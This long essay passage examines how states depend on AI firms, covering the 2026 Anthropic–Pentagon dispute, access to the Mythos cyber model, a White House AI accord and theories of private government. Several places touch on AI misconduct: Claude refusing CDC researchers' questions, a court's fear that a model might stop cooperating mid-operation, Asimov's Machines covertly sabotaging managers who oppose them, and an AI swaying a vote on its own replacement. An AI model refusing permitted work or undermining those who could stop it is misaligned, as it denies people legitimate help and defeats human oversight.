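The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried both compulsion and replacement in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

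That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

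Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments that relied on them six months to phase them out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that a government lawyer expected the phase-out of Claude to end by 30 September, seven months after Trump's order. In June, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the transition was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon still needed Claude during the phase-out, even though it had called Anthropic a threat. The military used Claude in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.

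Anthropic's two bans were in its usage policy, but the company could not enforce them. It couldn't see what the military typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter a model or switch it off after delivery. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic had a formal right to limit how Claude was used, but the Pentagon had real authority over that use. Musk, by contrast, could reportedly cut off an army by telling an engineer to do so, because SpaceX operates Starlink as a service. A state that holds its own copy of a model is much better protected against such an order.

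The department wanted to avoid needing a supplier's permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. If accurate, his account is the best evidence for the department's complaint that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policies.

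Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer would leave the decision to the military. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also objected to leaving such limits to a supplier, but he wanted Congress to write them into law so that people's rights would not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", the institute reported.

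The courts split over the government's actions against Anthropic. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, denied it due process and misused a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The department remained free to choose another supplier. The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one.

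Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person", not only adversaries. The majority held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

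The government "only had to win once", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), because either supply chain risk designation creates legal risks for contractors that use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

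So far neither side has given way on the original demand. Anthropic kept its two bans and lost the Pentagon as a customer, though on 19 November it listed its shares at a value of almost $2 trillion. The Pentagon also held to its policy. It lost Claude for the work Anthropic had restricted, but it could accept that loss because other suppliers were available. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

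Competition protected the state from a supplier's veto, as people who hold the third view would expect. It also weakened the restrictions, since a rival could win the business by accepting fewer of them. If Anthropic had been the only company with a suitable model, Hegseth would have had to accept the bans, use the Defense Production Act or go without one.

### Who may use the strongest cyber models

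The government had fewer alternatives for one kind of model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company did not release it to the public at first, because attackers could use the same flaws to break in. Instead it created Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos for defensive work.

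Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use its Mythos model. It later gave government partners access, which was free for national security customers. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with White House officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model at about that time. Less than two months earlier, the president had ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

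Michael told CNBC in May that the government was handling Mythos as "a separate national security moment", apart from the Pentagon's dispute. It seems the government could enforce its ban where substitutes existed and made an exception where they did not. The government depended on Anthropic, but the company had not asked it to drop the ban in return for access. If it had, officials would have faced a much harder choice than they did over Claude.

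OpenAI also controls who can use its models for security work. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it started in February 2026, security professionals who verify their identity can use its models with fewer restrictions. At both companies, executives wrote the admission rules. They had a good reason to limit access, and no public authority had a procedure ready for doing so. Still, a company that chooses which banks and agencies may search their systems with the best tool is distributing protection that people usually expect from the state.

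Governments outside the programme are in a weaker position. If a partner finds a flaw in a common operating system, the maker can issue a repair for every country at once, but this doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as its tax or pension system. Suppose a finance ministry's own staff would need ten months to find a flaw that the model finds in a day. Every month the ministry waits for access gives an attacker with a comparable tool another month to find the flaw first. The ministry cannot order an American company to give it access, so it has to ask the company or the US government, or wait for an openly available model that is good enough.

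The American government has tried to secure early access to the most advanced AI models, though companies can refuse to provide it. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for vetting these models for up to a month before their release, according to Newsday. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Some operators of critical infrastructure could also receive early access.

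The government had not published the framework by September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. Without the text, outsiders can't check what the companies have promised or whether the government offers them anything in return.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration now uses for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they might hack into systems. Each also promises that an internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it, and a board committee will oversee the process.

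The accord is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump also suggested a committee to oversee the industry, but it is unclear who would sit on it or whether companies would have to obey it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

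A constitution usually limits whoever holds power and gives someone else the means to enforce the limits. Under this document, a company that found its auditor too strict could replace the auditor or leave the accord, and its own directors would be best placed to object. Outside auditors might still find problems that a company had missed, and publicity could embarrass a company that broke its promises. The text also leaves open turning the commitments into law later, when a regulator could build on any standards the companies had developed.

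There is little evidence that the accord was a case of a state giving way to firms it depends on. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had been asking for government guardrails, while Trump prefers light regulation and worries about losing a race with China, so the executives received more freedom than some of them had requested. Dependence may have played a part, since a president who thinks the country will lose without these companies has a reason not to slow them. But seven months earlier, Trump had tried to destroy Anthropic's government business after the company refused him, so he apparently did not feel obliged to give way to it.

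### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time needed to replace the firm | Could the state compel it meanwhile? | Who set the rules until then? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | Generations | On paper, but orders took months to arrive | The company's governors in Asia | The state took over a ruined company from 1796 |
| English East India Company | 85 years from first controls to takeover | Increasingly, after it needed a loan | The company, later under ministers' direction | The Crown took over in 1858 |
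| Starlink in Ukraine | Years | Ukraine could not; the US had more influence | SpaceX | Ukraine accepted limits on coverage |
| Microsoft and the criminal court | Months to choose a substitute | No | The US government, through its sanctions | The court chose other software |
| Ant Group | The state did not need to replace it | Yes, within days | Chinese regulators | The firm gave way |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | About seven months | It threatened to, but did not try | Anthropic on paper, the Pentagon in practice | They parted, and litigation continues |
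| Mythos | Unknown | The US perhaps; other states could not | Anthropic | Agencies took the access it offered |

In the modern cases, the weakest parties were governments and institutions that depended on a foreign firm. The United States and China could hurt their own firms badly, but Ukraine and the court had to find another supplier or accept the limits. The fifth link in the chain, a state that gives way, is therefore most plausible when a small state depends on a foreign supplier. A large state could also weaken its position by letting one firm become irreplaceable, as Britain did in Bengal.

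Home states can also lose some control over companies. Singh and Reuel point out that companies can threaten to move abroad to deter regulation, and that technology accounted for 17.7% of Singapore's GDP in 2024. The threat is less credible from a company that needs a particular state's chips, electricity and military contracts. An AI-run firm with few employees to relocate might find moving easier, but it would still need data centres somewhere.

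No AI system in these cases made a decision that a state had to accept. Coen conquered the Banda Islands, Musk limited Starlink, Trump imposed the sanctions that cut off Khan, and Amodei and his colleagues chose Anthropic's two bans. Software carried out some of these decisions, for example by refusing connections outside the area where SpaceX allowed service, but a person had chosen that area.

The closest thing to an exception happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. It was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused to answer some of its researchers' questions. No executive had considered those questions, so in a narrow sense the model made the decision. But the agency did not have to accept the refusals. Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to change the arrangement.

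The appeals court cited refusals like these when it accepted the Pentagon's fear that a model might stop cooperating during an operation and people might die as a result. If a commander had ten minutes to identify an incoming missile and the model refused, being able to change suppliers in seven months would hardly help. Anthropic's training would have caused the refusal, though nobody at the company would have decided that case. The military could reduce the risk by keeping a second model ready and training staff to work without either, though this would be somewhat slower and more expensive.

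An AI-run firm would also change how a state exerts pressure. Chinese regulators summoned Ma, and Hegseth met Amodei and gave him a deadline. Officials facing a firm with no human in charge would have nobody to summon. They would need control of its bank accounts, its servers or the model itself, arranged before the dispute began. Late preparation would do more harm because an AI-run firm could act faster. Brakel notes that the Dutch company could act only as fast as its human officers, while an AI system can start thousands of copies of itself. China took ten days to move from Ma's speech to a halt, and in that time an automated lender could rewrite the terms of every loan it offered many times.

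## Whether rule by a firm or its AI could be legitimate

A firm that a government can't replace might still run the country's ports better than officials did. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished output legitimacy, which a government earns by solving people's problems, from input legitimacy, which it has when its decisions reflect their wishes. When firms govern, they mostly claim output legitimacy, and the same claim could be made for an AI that governed well.

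### From taxi commissions to apps

In the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond describes the shift from taxis to ride-hailing apps as a small change of regime, from a public commission to competing private platforms. Cities used to decide who could drive a taxi and what the fare would be. Uber and Lyft replaced the licence with ratings and the fixed fare with a calculated price. By Hammond's figures, taxis' share of such trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years.

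Hammond expects the same to happen elsewhere as AI makes monitoring and enforcement cheap. Businesses would take disputes to AI arbitrators instead of crowded courts, and shoppers would trust an AI underwriter more than a food inspector. By the 2040s, cities might reincorporate as company towns. Hammond calls this future "techno-feudalist" and warns that it will happen if government barely changes. He would prefer a state that uses AI itself but stays within limits.

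Hammond also explains why people might accept private rule. He thinks privately owned airports tend to be nicer, even though airports search and scan their passengers. Competition, reputation and contracts can make a company easier to trust than a government. But companies don't have to respect people's rights in the way governments do. In an earlier essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond imagines a nearly perfect lie detector. The US Constitution would let an accused person refuse a police test. Federal law bars employers from compelling polygraph tests, but he thinks nobody could enforce the ban once a hidden camera could read an employee's face.

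New York's change of regime was less complete than Hammond suggests. The taxi commission still licenses the apps' drivers. The city capped the number of app vehicles in 2018, and the commission set minimum pay for app drivers the next year. Drivers could already switch between Uber and Lyft, but they won the pay rule by pressuring elected politicians. Even *Taxis Taxis and Governance in the Vehicle For Hire Industry* (2020), which argues that private governance suits the industry best, lists labour, tax and liability law as part of what governs it.

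The stakes are also small so far. Ride-hailing accounts for about 0.4% of trips in the United States, according to *Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation*, so most people could still get to work if a city banned every app. That could change if driverless cars become cheap. By the spring of 2026, Waymo offered rides to anyone with a smartphone in six American cities, according to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026).

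### States as companies, and Asimov's machines

Curtis Yarvin, an American blogger who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, proposed in *Patchwork* (2008) that today's countries be replaced with thousands of small ones, each owned and run by a joint-stock company. Shareholders would choose the chief executive through a board that could also dismiss him. Residents would have no vote, but they could move, and Yarvin expected the companies to govern well to keep their residents.

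A resident can leave only if another company admits her, and a company run for profit has little reason to admit someone old or ill. If AI did most of the work, the company might not want many healthy residents either. Hammond objects that small states would be easy to conquer, so they would merge with their neighbours and sign treaties for protection until they had rebuilt the large states they were meant to replace. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* points out that a chief executive is not sovereign even in his own company, and argues that a state run as a corporation would become an oligarchy.

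In the statement from the Office of the President of Argentina, Milei took his example of a good machine ruler from Isaac Asimov's story "Evidence" (1946). Stephen Byerley is running for mayor, and his opponents say he is a robot. Asimov's robots cannot harm human beings, so Byerley seems to prove he is human by punching a heckler. Susan Calvin, the robot expert in the stories, thinks a robot would make an excellent official because it could not be cruel or corrupt. She also suspects that the heckler was another robot. If so, Byerley won by deceiving the voters, although Milei remembered him as scrupulously honest.

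In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Byerley leads a world government and four Machines plan the economy. War and hunger have ended, but small things are going wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule. Calvin works out that the Machines are causing these errors on purpose, to remove managers who belong to a society that opposes the Machines. The Machines have reasoned that humanity would suffer if anyone stopped them.

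In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces, climate and war had always decided it. She is right that nobody controls a recession. But the Machines, unlike a recession, singled out managers who opposed them and gave them no explanation or chance to appeal.

### Anderson's private government

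Elizabeth Anderson calls this kind of power private government. In *Private Government* (2017), she defines government much as Hale did, and calls it private when the people under it cannot hold it to account. Both an absolute monarchy and a state-owned factory whose workers had no say would qualify.

Anderson describes the ordinary American workplace as a dictatorship in which everyone has a superior they did not elect and cannot remove, orders change without notice, and the government owns all the equipment. Walmart has banned casual remarks between staff on duty as "time theft", and Apple's shop workers have spent up to half an hour a day, unpaid, waiting for bag searches. Anderson estimates that a quarter of American workers already know they live under a dictatorship, and that another 55% are one arbitrary decision away from realizing it.

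Elizabeth Anderson accepts that firms need managers. In an interview in IPPR's *How employers rule our lives*, she says that any large organisation will have a government, and asks why that government has to be a dictatorship. She answers that the state made it one. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so workers start with almost no protection. She says the reply that workers can quit is "like saying that Mussolini wasn't a dictator, because Italians could emigrate".

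The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Anderson's lectures at Princeton and published a revised version of his reply in her book. In his *Tanner lecture comment*, Cowen (2015) argued that companies try to be pleasant and tolerant mainly to attract and keep talented people. Large firms pay better than small ones and tend to be more tolerant. He cited a study which found that even Walmart had little power over local labour markets outside parts of the rural South and centre. He added that an employer with such power might offer workers more freedom, since it could then pay them less. He agreed that many jobs are too hard to leave, but blamed policies that tie health insurance and immigration status to a particular employer.

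Anderson answered, according to Macedo's *Introduction* to the book, that abuse is far more widespread than Cowen allows, especially among less skilled workers, who face wage theft, unpredictable schedules and sexual harassment. The respect workers get is roughly proportional to their market value, so competition protects a software engineer much better than a warehouse packer. Cetty, in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, supports her on how hard it is to leave a job. He cites a survey in which 18% of workers were under an agreement not to join a competitor. More than 30% of those who signed such agreements first heard of them after accepting the job.

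Cowen's argument works reasonably well for people whom employers compete to hire. An AI-run firm would need few such people, so competition for workers would restrain it less while its software gained authority.

### Leaving and having a say

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it by complaining, organising or voting (voice). Econlib's *Exit and Voice* (2012), a response to Anderson's case for workplace democracy, prefers exit in economic life. It argues that someone who dislikes how Walmart treats its staff can go to Costco, and that if she has no other choice, that is her problem and not Walmart's.

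The option to quit protects a worker only from rules that would cost him more than leaving. Suppose a new dispatch rule costs a courier $40 a month. If he can join another company after losing $200 in pay, leaving is worth it once he expects the rule to last more than five months. If one company handles every delivery in the region and he would have to spend $6,000 retraining, leaving is worth it only if he expects the rule to last more than twelve and a half years, so the company can impose much worse rules before he leaves. Even several rival companies would give him little choice if they all rented the same AI model, because the same system would judge him at each one.

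Leaving can also make things worse for those who stay. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways remained bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about quality had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to demand improvement. But people also need to be able to leave if they are to speak up freely. LPE Project's *Worker Voice, Worker Power* argues that many people are afraid to speak up because they need the job to survive.

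A customer with no alternative to a firm can only hope that it will listen, whereas a voter who can't leave her country can still help remove its government. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who also replied to Anderson, gave three reasons why subordination at work might matter less than subordination to a state. Jobs are easier to leave than countries, people have more choice about where they work than about which state governs them, and a democratic state can overrule employers. All three reasons depend on the firm being fairly weak. A courier with one possible employer can't easily leave and had little choice when he joined, and a state that relies on the firm may not dare to overrule it.

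### An aligned AI still has somebody's aims

If engineers could make a firm's AI reliably pursue the aims they gave it, this would remove the danger of the system having its own goals, but somebody would still have to choose the aims.

If the AI serves its owner, everyone else depends on her good intentions. Kolodny suggests that people may object to living under a boss's discretion even when she uses it only for good purposes. The owner could also die or sell the firm, and an AI that faithfully carried out a kind owner's wishes would do the same for a cruel successor.

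An AI that served the law would have a better claim to legitimacy in a democracy, since voters choose the legislators. But the law leaves most decisions inside a firm open. In much of the United States, an AI manager could lawfully dismiss a worker for something he said at home. A firm that operates abroad also affects people who never voted for its home country's legislators.

A written charter could fill some of these gaps, for example by telling a delivery company's AI to divide work fairly. Suppose two couriers have twelve jobs to share, and the cyclist completes two an hour while the van driver completes four. If fairness means equal jobs, each gets six, and the cyclist works three hours while the driver works an hour and a half. If it means equal hours, the cyclist gets four jobs and the driver gets eight. The AI could follow the charter in good faith either way, so whoever decides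 what "fairly" means is making the rule.

### Where a mandate could come from

A small shop run by an AI needs no public mandate, because its customers can go elsewhere. When people cannot practically avoid a firm's rules, good performance alone gives the firm a weaker claim to govern them.

A legislature could grant such a firm a public charter that sets out its AI's aims and expires on a fixed date. The BBC works under a similar royal charter. The current one ends in December 2027, and each renewal gives ministers and the public a chance to reconsider its terms. But a government that depends on the firm may renew the charter whatever the firm has done, as Parliament did for the East India Company. The company taxed the people of Bengal, who had no vote in that Parliament.

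The public could also help to write the charter. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. Roughly half of the ideas matched the company's own list, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version. The exercise showed that training a model on rules written by the public is technically possible, but Anthropic designed it and remained free to ignore the result. People outside the United States took no part, although they use the company's models too.

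Letting workers vote for the firm's board is closest to what Anderson wants. She admires German codetermination, under which workers elect some of a company's directors. Cowen cited a study that put the cost of codetermination at about 26% of shareholder value. That study compared boards split equally between worker and shareholder representatives with boards where workers held a third of the seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared firms that had to give workers a third of the seats with similar firms that did not. It found no effect on wages and, if anything, more investment. A minority of seats therefore seems cheaper than Cowen's figure suggests, but it may not give workers much power.

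In an AI-run firm, worker directors would have hardly any employees to represent. Suppose a delivery company has five employees, 3,000 couriers who are contractors, and 400,000 customers. If everyone had one vote, customers would outnumber couriers 133 to one and could vote for cheaper deliveries at the couriers' expense. Reserving seats for couriers would help, but someone would have to decide how many. The directors would also need enough information to question the AI, or their authority would be mostly formal.

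Facebook tried letting users vote on its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result needed roughly 300 million voters, and the company went ahead with the changes. A firm that writes its own election rules can set a turnout threshold that is impossible to meet, and most users may not care enough to vote until something goes badly wrong.

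A right to replace the system would rely less on constant attention. A court, a regulator or a vote of the people affected could order the firm to switch to another AI while the warehouses and vans kept working. A low threshold for the vote might let people remove a system for enforcing an unpopular but sensible rule, while a high one could make the right as useless as Facebook's votes. The replacement might come from the same vendor. The right would also be of little use without a second system ready, so a charter could require the firm to run on one for a week every year. Somebody independent would have to run any vote on replacement, because an AI that handled most of a country's messages could influence whether people voted to keep it.
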